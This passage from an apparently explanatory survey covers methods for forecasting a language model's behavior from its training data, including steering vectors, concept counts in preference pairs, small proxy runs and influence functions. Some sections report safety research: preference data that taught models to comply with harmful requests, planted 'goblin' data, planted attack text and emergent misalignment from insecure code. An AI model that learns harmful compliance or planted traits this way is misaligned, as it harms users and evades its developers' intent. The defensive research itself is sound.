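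For one of the instruction datasets, adding the average raised the unsafe rate from about 41% to 47%, but subtracting it also raised the rate, to 48%. If the average captured what the data would teach, subtracting it should have lowered the rate. Some of the predicted increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, although adding a random vector lowered the rate to 36%.

The choice of α is another weakness. The main text describes choosing "the best result" for values between 0 and 8, but the appendix describes using the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. A forecaster could follow the second rule, but not the first if "best" means closest to the real outcome.

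On a single A100 GPU, MDF took between 10% and 27% as long as fine-tuning, or roughly 20% overall. Averaging over four examples was enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise. But every example in that dataset carried the same bias, and the researchers did not test mixtures of biased and ordinary text.

### Asking a model or measuring it

A simpler approach is to show a language model the training data and ask it to predict the effects of training on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues tried this for the failures in their fine-tuning experiments. They scored forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Frontier models that read 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behavior did worse than chance.

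Reading the data became much more useful once the forecaster could learn from past outcomes. A more elaborate system that did this reached 0.80. One model searched the dataset for harmful patterns and wrote a report, and a second rated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehavior. A regression then combined these ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and the target model's tendency to show it before training.

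In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found evidence that internal representations can contain information missing from a description. They fine-tuned four base models toward each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's account of how its models should behave, and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one strengthened the other (rank correlation 0.05). The best measures based on the models' internal activity while reading examples of each value predicted this better (0.45).

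### Concepts in preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied the pairs of chosen and rejected answers used in preference training. They still use counting, but they count concepts that the model represents internally. To find these, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match something a person can name, such as a refusal or a religious text. They group features that tend to be active together into broader concepts.

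For each pair of answers, a feature scores +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. A concept's score is the average over its features. The researchers also cluster the pairs by topic and calculate

Δ = average score inside the cluster − average score outside it.

The subtraction removes differences that appear throughout the dataset, such as chosen answers being longer. Suppose the concept of refusal scores −0.4 in a cluster of crime stories and +0.1 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.5, which suggests training will teach the model to refuse less often when a request comes as a crime story.

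The researchers tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, and comparing the model's responses before and after. The predicted changes in concepts explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes. A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

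The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the 90% may not hold for other prompts. Preference training directly rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so a close match between data and behavior is less surprising here than it would be in pretraining.

The most important finding, on safety, was that Dolci contains many pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire, the company that did the research, gives the example of a request for details of an illegal gun modification, supposedly for a thriller. The model refused before preference training and tried to help afterward. Tests on four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters confirmed that preference training made them refuse fewer harmful requests. Subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the training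 reward was the most consistent way to restore refusals while keeping most of the gain in general ability.

The method also found problems that broad tests missed. Overall flattery barely changed, but the model began to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. The researchers could only partly prevent this, so a developer who can predict a behavior may still be unable to remove it.

In another test, Bhalla and colleagues planted references to goblins in 5% of the fine-tuning and preference data. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated questions, and several changes to training greatly reduced the mentions. Goodfire reports that its tool also identified the planted topic. But the researchers built the experiment's detector from separate examples of goblin text, so the published result mainly shows that they could remove a trait they already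 knew about. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform, and has a financial interest in these results.

### What pretraining would require

Both MDF and Goodfire's method need a model that already represents the meaning of the text. A new model starts pretraining with random parameters, so its hidden states contain almost no information about meaning. A developer would have to use an earlier model instead and assume that the new one will represent the text in a similar way.

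This assumption has some support. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that which values were similar was largely consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. But all of these models had finished pretraining. An earlier model has also learned much of what the corpus teaches, so its response may reveal little about which facts and skills a new model will learn from scratch.

Pretraining documents also lack the comparison that preference pairs provide, but a developer could compare the concepts in a candidate corpus with those in a reference corpus whose effects are known. Pairs may not be essential, since Bhalla and colleagues adapted their method to fine-tuning data without pairs and used it to find a large cluster of unwanted fan fiction.

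A single average over a web corpus would be of little use, because a trait present in 0.1% of documents would contribute only 0.1% of the average. The developer would have to divide the corpus into groups and test each one separately. Running a model as large as the planned one over the whole corpus would take about a third as much computation as training it on that corpus. Using a smaller model or a random sample would take less computation but could miss rare material.

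Even an accurate forecast of the base model's behavior might not predict how it behaves after fine-tuning. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can link two behaviors without visibly changing either one. The link appears only when later fine-tuning on one behavior brings out the other.

Midtraining is probably the easiest place to start because a partly trained model already exists by then. Goodfire plans to extend its tool to that stage but has not yet reported results.

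### Ranking corpora with small runs

A proxy run, a small training run used to predict a larger one, needs no existing model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well such runs predict which corpus is best. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds per combination, for a total of 1,050 models. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

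Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. A model with 15% as many parameters as the large one therefore needs about 2% as much computation (0.15 squared). Testing all 25 corpora at this size takes a little more than half as much computation as one large run.

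Eight methods that fitted a trend across several model sizes did no better than ranking corpora at one size with the same amount of computation. A fitted trend can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot, but errors in the fitted trends seem to cancel out this advantage.

Some abilities were much easier to forecast than others. Tiny models could rank corpora for ARC Easy, a test of school science. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy improved forecasts for many tests. It raised the share of correct choices between corpora from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests, but did not help with two mathematics tests.

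The result of a proxy run also depends on its settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same corpus, one with more duplicates removed. Slightly increasing the learning rate changed which version performed better. Developers usually tune this rate for the corpus they choose, so a comparison at one fixed rate can favor the wrong corpus.

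The researchers explain this by approximating the change in test loss after one update:

change in loss ≈ −ηA + η²B/2.

Here η is the learning rate, A measures how well the update from the training text matches the one that would most improve the test loss, and B measures the effect of curvature. When η is very small, the squared term is negligible and the ranking depends mainly on A. Training the small models at a very low learning rate raised the rank correlation with tuned 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95 across 23 corpora. This result is about loss on general text, so it does not show that the same runs can forecast particular behaviors.

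### Getting more from each small model

A small model may fail every problem on a difficult test and still assign a higher probability to some correct solutions than to others. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this to compare models too weak for an ordinary test. They give each model a solution written by an expert (who can be a person or a stronger model) and record the model's predictions at every token. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

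In their best-known result, a combination of these metrics had a mean rank correlation of 0.81 with the performance of 18 reasoning models on difficult tests, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The researchers learned the combination from four tests and checked it on two others. All 18 models were already trained, so this result does not show that the metrics can forecast behavior from a corpus.

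Patel and colleagues used *DataDecide* models of only 4 million parameters to rank the 25 corpora. The ranking from their best metric was correct for more than 85% of pairs of corpora, using about 0.001% of the computation of the target run. Reaching the same accuracy with ordinary test scores took about 10,000 times as much computation. The 85% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected the best of many metrics after seeing how they performed.

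Developers can also use the metrics to forecast the later stages of a run that has already begun. For OLMo 3 7B, the researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy on ten tests at step 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss. A developer could use such a forecast to stop an unpromising run early, though the evidence comes from a single model.

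### Learning from models that already exist

Another option is to use models that other developers have already trained. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected information on 92 open base models, including their size, design, number of training tokens and mix of data sources. They trained a regression to predict each model's scores on 12 benchmarks from this information, and tested it on models left out of the fitting.

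Adding details of the data and design reduced the average error by 3% to 28% compared with using only model size and token count. The error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points on Lambada, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, but only from 4.0 to 3.5 on MMLU. The researchers used the same 92 models to select the most helpful details, which may exaggerate the gain.

Some of those details would also be unavailable before training. Many developers do not publish their data mix, so the researchers generated free-form text with each finished model and classified it as web text, code, books and so on to estimate the mix. For web text, the estimated shares had a correlation of 0.92 with the documented ones. A developer planning a new model would know the real mix, but could not use other features of the model's generated text because that text would not exist yet.

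The regression suggested that 15% to 25% code balances programming and language ability well, and that more web text makes models less truthful. Because developers who use more code may also differ in other ways that affect performance, the researchers tested both ideas by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures. The results mostly agreed with the regression, although one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. The regression also can't extrapolate beyond the range of model sizes used to build it.

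### What only a large model learns

Proxy runs work best for abilities that improve gradually with model size. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. But it points out that researchers cannot use a small model to study a behavior that emerges only above a certain size.

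Limited capacity is one reason for such a gap, because the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact falls as models grow. If a proxy can learn only facts that occur at least once per million tokens, the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured implies that a model 100 times larger could learn some that occur once per 200 million. Adding or removing facts between those two frequencies would barely change the proxy's answers about them.

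This can also reverse the ranking of two datasets. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model learned more biographies when they removed almost half of them from its training data. A model large enough to learn the whole set would learn fewer after the same change, so a developer who relied on the small model would choose the wrong dataset for the large one.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the same amount of planted text made one attack far more effective on the largest model than on the smallest. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have greatly underestimated the safety risk.

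More sensitive measurements help only when the small model has begun to learn the behavior but does not yet show it in its answers. Runs at several sizes can reveal a rising trend, but if the behavior is absent from all of them, they do not show at what size it might appear. A harmful behavior in a proxy run is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is only weak evidence that a much larger model will be safe.

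## Tracing a behavior back to training documents

When a small training run produces an unwanted behavior, the developer knows that something in the corpus probably caused it, but not what to look for in the next corpus. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behavior. It needs a trained model, so it cannot forecast anything alone. But if the most influential documents share a property that nobody had thought to measure, such as a format or style, a forecaster can look for it in new text.

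### Finding a match and finding a cause

The simplest way to connect an output to the corpus is to search for its words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this over trillions of training tokens by extending infini-gram, the search engine based on sorted suffixes. The tool looks for maximal spans, which are runs of tokens in the output that appear word for word in the training data and can't be extended without losing the match. It then uses BM25, a keyword score that gives rare words more weight, to rank the documents that contain these spans.

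Matching exact text works for tracing copied text but poorly for reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many programs share, so for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first.

Even an exact match does not show that a document caused the output. Thousands of pages state that Paris is the capital of France, and a model would almost certainly still learn this if any one of them were removed. A document can also help a model answer a question without containing the answer, as Ruis and colleagues found for documents that show how to calculate a slope. The direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every passage in C4 would take 365 million training runs.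 Influence functions estimate this effect from a single trained model.

### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for its loss on a training example z, and J(θ) for its average loss over all N examples. The behavior is some quantity f(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular answer. To see how much z matters, give it a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

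J(θ) + εL(z, θ).

At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the slope of a quantity as that parameter rises. If ε increases slightly from zero, the parameters have to move to keep the equation true. Differentiating it with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

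H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters change. Multiplying the movement of the parameters by the gradient of the behavior gives the influence function:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient of the behavior shows which parameter changes would strengthen it, and the gradient of the example shows which way the example pushes the parameters. The inverse curvature matrix determines how far they would move before the rest of the training data counteracted the push. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form, in which a positive score predicts that giving an example more weight strengthens the behavior. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence divided by −N.

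Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training documents. The log-probability f of some answer increases at a rate of 1 with each parameter, so ∇f = (1, 1). The average loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, with no interaction between them. The inverse of the curvature matrix therefore has 0.25 and 2 on its diagonal. The table compares three documents.

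| Document | Gradient of its loss | Score without curvature | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| C | (−2, 1) | 1 | −1.5 |

For document B, the calculation is −(1 × 0.25 × 0 + 1 × 2 × (−1)) = 2. Document A has a larger gradient than B, but on a parameter that the other documents constrain tightly. Document C appears to support the answer if curvature is ignored, but including curvature shows that it makes the answer less likely.

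Removing B should change the log-probability by −2/1,000, which lowers the answer's probability by about 0.2%. If the corpus contained 100 documents like B, their summed scores would predict that removing them all lowers the probability by about 18%. That prediction is less reliable, because the gradients and the curvature change as documents are removed. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the summed scores of documents do not equal the effect of the group.

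### Making the calculation feasible

A model with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 10^18 entries, far too many to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single minimum from which the loss curves upward in every direction. Developers usually stop training a large model before it reaches a minimum, and in some directions its loss is flat or curves downward. If the second curvature in the example were zero, inverting the matrix would require dividing by zero.

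Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation of H with no negative curvature, and λ is a damping constant added to the curvature in every direction. In the example, λ = 0.5 raises the curvatures to 4.5 and 1, which reduces B's influence from 2 to 1 and A's from 0.5 to 0.44.

Damping also changes what the score means. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), which cites *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the damped score gives the exact effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one document better or worse while keeping its parameters and predictions close to their current values. Training from scratch without the document could have a different result.

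The matrix is still too large, so researchers approximate it further. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a method called EK-FAC to large language models. EK-FAC treats the layers of a network as independent. Within each layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs, so it can approximate the layer's curvature matrix using two much smaller matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights and a curvature matrix with about 280 trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have only 16.8 million entries each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along the main directions, a step that the simpler K-FAC omits.

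Gradient projection also saves space. *TRAK* (2023) and later methods multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which makes it much shorter while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. Researchers can then store one short list of numbers per document and reuse it for every question.

Tracing along checkpoints uses the history of training instead of only its end. The simplest version, TracIn, compares the gradients of the example and the behavior at several checkpoints and adds up the results. More exact versions follow the effect of an example through every later update. In the formula that Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from, each later update multiplies the effect by

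1 − η × curvature,

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the multiplier in the two-parameter example is 0.6 for the first parameter and 0.95 for the second. After ten updates, only 0.6% of document A's push remains, compared with 60% of document B's. Unlike the influence function, this calculation takes the order of the documents into account.

Model size alone no longer rules these methods out. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*dattri-LLM*, 2026) ran several of them on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. But each of their speed tests scored only 512 short sequences, while a pretraining corpus contains billions.

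### Influential text that does not state the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and ranked all 365 million passages in that corpus by their influence on the model's prediction of each of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, shortens each gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature, and scales all gradients to the same length so that long passages do not dominate. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

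For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact, compared with 84.5% for a BM25 keyword search. Training the finished model for one extra step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for those from the keyword search. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points, while sentences labeled as stating the fact raised it by 0.52.

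Many of the influential passages supported a good guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage for this answer was about a professor with the same first name. For a question about one person's native language, the top passage gave the person's birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely. Other passages only mentioned the answer, which may make the model more likely to give it in general. A few were irrelevant, such as a podcast advertisement that ranked first for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

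The one-step test suits TrackStar, since both measure small changes to the finished model. Neither shows which passages first taught the model a fact. If a model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, another passage stating this produces almost no gradient at the end of training. This may be one reason passages that state the fact were less common among the top results for the most frequent facts.

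A forecaster who counts only statements of a fact therefore misses other influences on the model's guesses, including how often the answer appears overall and which names are associated with which countries. This omission matters most for rare facts, for which Chang and colleagues found more passages that matched only part of a name.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined attribution with retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia. For each fact it learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that half was too common. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model must have guessed or inferred many of the answers, or learned them from sentences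 the filter missed.

The researchers focused on the 261 facts that only the first model got right, because these seemed to depend on the removed text. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 19% mentioned both halves of the fact and 66% mentioned just one. The method may partly explain this pattern, because scaling gradients to the same length gives a single mention extra weight in a very short text. About 22% of the top sentences had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

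Results for grammar varied by construction. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the construction. For pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a keyword search found these pronouns every time. Many of the others were still related. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both require a pronoun that matches "boy".

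### Why repetition hides the source

When a model learns a fact from natural text, nobody knows for certain which documents taught it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, and made-up rules for sorting objects. Only these documents could have taught the model the answers, so the researchers could check how many of the documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

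The researchers varied one property of the data at a time. With one document for each of 50 functions, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. The researchers also added distractors, which had the same format as the test questions but described irrelevant functions. These reduced TRAK's success almost to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. Keyword search did well throughout, because made-up names are easy to match.

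Redundancy is a serious problem for work on pretraining, where the facts that models learn best tend to appear in thousands of documents. Better estimates of each document's influence may not solve it completely, because if 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them hardly changes the model. An accurate score for each would therefore be close to zero, even though the group is essential.

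Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how methods calculate a document's score. The usual score averages over all the tokens in a document, although only a few of them state the fact. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

gradient of the loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where p is the probability the model gives to the token and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.99, the gradient of the loss is only 1% as large as the other one. A token that states the fact therefore counts for almost nothing once the model has learned it well.

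The researchers switched to the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test on invented facts, this raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also used TRAK with the new gradient to rank documents in a fact-tracing dataset of real facts. When they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model, accuracy fell by up to 40%, compared with 8% for TRAK's original ranking. These experiments used fine-tuning, and the test on invented facts covered only one-token answers, so the size of the gain in pretraining is unknown.

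### Do the scores predict what happens when the data change?

A forecaster needs to know how a model would behave if the corpus were different. The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts this. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and, for each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples. They check how closely the ranking of the models by these totals matches their ranking by actual loss. The score is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for a useless one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) reports only about 0.21 for the attribution method TRAK on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Part of the shortfall comes from random variation between training runs, which no method could predict.

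Deng and colleagues examined where errors come from in methods that follow the whole course of training. They repeated training with one example left out of a single update and compared the actual effect with the estimated one. The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing methods assume a simple rule called SGD, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps a running record of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tested, and from 0.16 to 0.28 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At the lowest learning rate, the correlation for Llama with this correction was 0.67.

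The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of updates between the example and the end of training. Pretraining uses high learning rates and hundreds of thousands of updates, so estimates for documents used early in training are likely to be especially poor.

#### Removing and suppressing toxic text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions on toxic language. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on 1 billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by how much each one raised the probability of toxic sentences. They then deleted the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Deleting up to 10% of the data cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half cut it by 33%, but the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

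For comparison, removing the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged cut the same model's average toxicity score by 39%. The classifier had an advantage because it also produced the toxicity scores. Still, the comparison suggests that, for a behavior this visible in the text, the standard influence ranking was less useful than classifying documents by their content.

Coalson and colleagues found that many documents scored high because of common words and punctuation. To find the toxic text more precisely, they subtracted each example's influence on harmless sentences, scored individual tokens instead of whole documents, and gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens. They also included the tokens next to each high-scoring one. The final selection made up 2% of the corpus.

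They kept these tokens in the training data but changed the training objective to penalize the model for giving them a high probability. Across four models with up to 1 billion parameters, the average toxicity score fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. The increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was small for the 160-million-parameter model but reached 19% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

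The improvement does not show that the selected 2% caused most of the toxicity, because penalizing a toxic word teaches a model to avoid it, which is a stronger intervention than removing the word from the corpus. Matlin and colleagues point out that the study leaves open whether a token classifier that needs little compute would work as well. The weak effect of deleting documents is more relevant to a forecast about which text to include.

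#### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Luo and colleagues studied how fine-tuned models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four models, they used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage this behavior and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

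Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers worked much better. Rewriting them as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as attempts to help made the models decline less often. These effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

The scores therefore identified questions where a different answer would change the model, but did not reliably predict the effect of adding or removing the original examples. This is a problem for forecasting, because the influence function is supposed to predict that effect. Rewriting is also harder to apply to pretraining data, since most documents do not divide neatly into a question and an answer.

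#### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Attribution is most useful when the relevant text does not resemble the behavior, as in emergent misalignment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from two models, one Qwen and one Mistral, that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones by comparing each program's gradient with those of the answers. A randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a secure one 60% of the time for Qwen and 87% of the time for Mistral; chance would give 50%.

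The gradients came from models that were already misaligned, so this result explains the behavior only after the fact. The researchers then scored data before training on it. They took Tulu 3, an open collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers from a separate dataset. Scoring the collection took only about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, because the method uses just the last four blocks of the network and ignores curvature.

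Models fine-tuned on the remaining data were more resistant to an attack that adds an automatically generated string to a harmful request. The attack's success rate was up to 22% lower than after training on the full collection. Filtering with a language model as the judge worked less well. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems written as stories, which few people would think to count when forecasting safety. Reddy and colleagues describe these as possible sources of the problem. A forecaster would still need to vary each one separately, because they may only appear alongside the text that causes it.

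#### The data behind an internal circuit

Researchers can also trace a component inside a model back to training documents. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) replaced the behavior f in the influence function with a measure of how well an induction head copies earlier text, and used only that head's parameters. They applied this to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, over the part of pretraining when these heads form.

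Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the text in that stretch, made the heads form later or more weakly, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had almost no effect. The most influential text was highly repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of meaningless characters.

However, the heads eventually reached about the same strength in all versions. They also grew stronger when the researchers excluded a random 95% of the examples. The influential text therefore affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. Aoyama and colleagues found that repetition mainly affected the heads' strength, perhaps because they varied it throughout training rather than only around the time the heads form.

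Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns in the influential examples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Text based on results from the smallest model made induction heads form sooner in the larger models too. The researchers had used attribution to find a property they could reproduce in new data, which is more useful for forecasting than a list of documents alone.

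### Using one model's results to plan the next

An influence function needs a trained model because its gradients and curvature depend on what the model has already learned. A developer therefore has to start with an earlier or smaller model, as with the methods that read hidden states. Matlin and colleagues note that accuracy close to chance limits what attribution can find, so the behavior must be at least detectable in that model.

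Small models can be a reasonable substitute for large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Models with 57 million parameters generally ranked the datasets much as 760-million-parameter models did, using 1/175 of the computation. Models with 40 million parameters were less reliable on two question-answering tests. In experiments on image classifiers, attribution scores from models 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's behavior almost as well as its own scores did, although neither predicted it well.

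Coalson and colleagues found that a small model could also select toxic tokens for a larger one. Scoring 1 billion tokens took 145 hours with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 7.5 hours with the smallest Pythia model, and the choice between them made little difference to the final toxicity. Both models scored the same text that the larger one then trained on, so this does not show that the results would carry over to another corpus.

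To use attribution in a forecast, a developer could trace the behavior in a small model, read the most influential documents and propose a shared property that might cause it. Because the documents may share other properties too, the developer would then train small models on data with more and less of the proposed one. If the behavior changed as expected, the developer could count the documents with that property in the new corpus and predict the larger model's behavior before training it.

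Some properties will probably matter differently in a larger model. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew and trained on more text, more of the influential passages stated the fact in question. A forecaster who relies on a small model might therefore give too much weight to loosely related text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics becomes more important later in training, measured by how far it moves a model toward its final parameters. A forecaster who relies on a short training run could therefore underestimate the importance of such text.

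Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution is worth the extra computation only if the properties it reveals help developers choose better data than they could with methods such as filtering by perplexity or with a classifier. They propose testing this on a new corpus, giving each method the same total amount of computation, including any used to discover the property. They have not yet run the comparison.

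## Testing a forecast before relying on it

A developer who has used attribution to find an important property of the training text still has only a hypothesis about the next model. To test it, the developer has to write down a prediction, train the model and check whether the prediction was more accurate than a simple guess.

### Fixing the forecast and its score

The written forecast should specify the behavior and the prompts that measure it, the unit and window for the counts, the formula that turns counts into probabilities, and the scoring rule. Any constants in the formula have to come from earlier models. An auditor should hold a dated copy.

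For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the model recalls a fact, a simple scoring rule is the Brier score. This is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the model recalls the fact and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the model is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

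A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The earlier model recalled 30% of rare facts and 70% of common ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, a forecast of 50% for every fact scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows both recall rates would expect to score 0.21, only slightly better.

Useful baselines include an earlier model's average accuracy, its result on each question, and the same formula applied to counts from a different corpus. The last baseline shows whether the forecast depends on the particular corpus used.

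Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of baseline matters in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They counted how often short phrases from quiz questions appeared in the 1.3-trillion-token training corpus of a 7-billion-parameter model. The best counts distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model's confidence worked better, but nobody can measure it before training.

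On one set of questions, a decision tree spotted wrong answers with 59% accuracy using confidence alone and 73% using both confidence and counts. But a simple cutoff on confidence reached 64%, so more than a third of the 14-point gain came from comparing against a weak baseline. On another set, adding counts improved the tree's accuracy only from 77% to 78%.

### When frequent facts have easier questions

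A confound is a factor that affects both the count and the behavior, so the two are correlated even if one has little effect on the other. For example, if a test contains 1,000 questions about frequent entities and 1,000 about rare ones, and the questions about frequent entities tend to be easier, a model could score higher on them even if frequency had little effect.

| | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
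|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities | 80% (800 questions) | 40% (200 questions) | 72% |
| Rare entities | 70% (200 questions) | 30% (800 questions) | 38% |

The raw gap is 34 percentage points, but among equally difficult questions it is only 10. To adjust for difficulty, the forecaster calculates the gap at each level of difficulty z and weights it by that level's share of the whole test:

effect = sum over z of [P(correct | frequent, z) − P(correct | rare, z)] × P(z).

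Half of the questions are easy, so this gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points.

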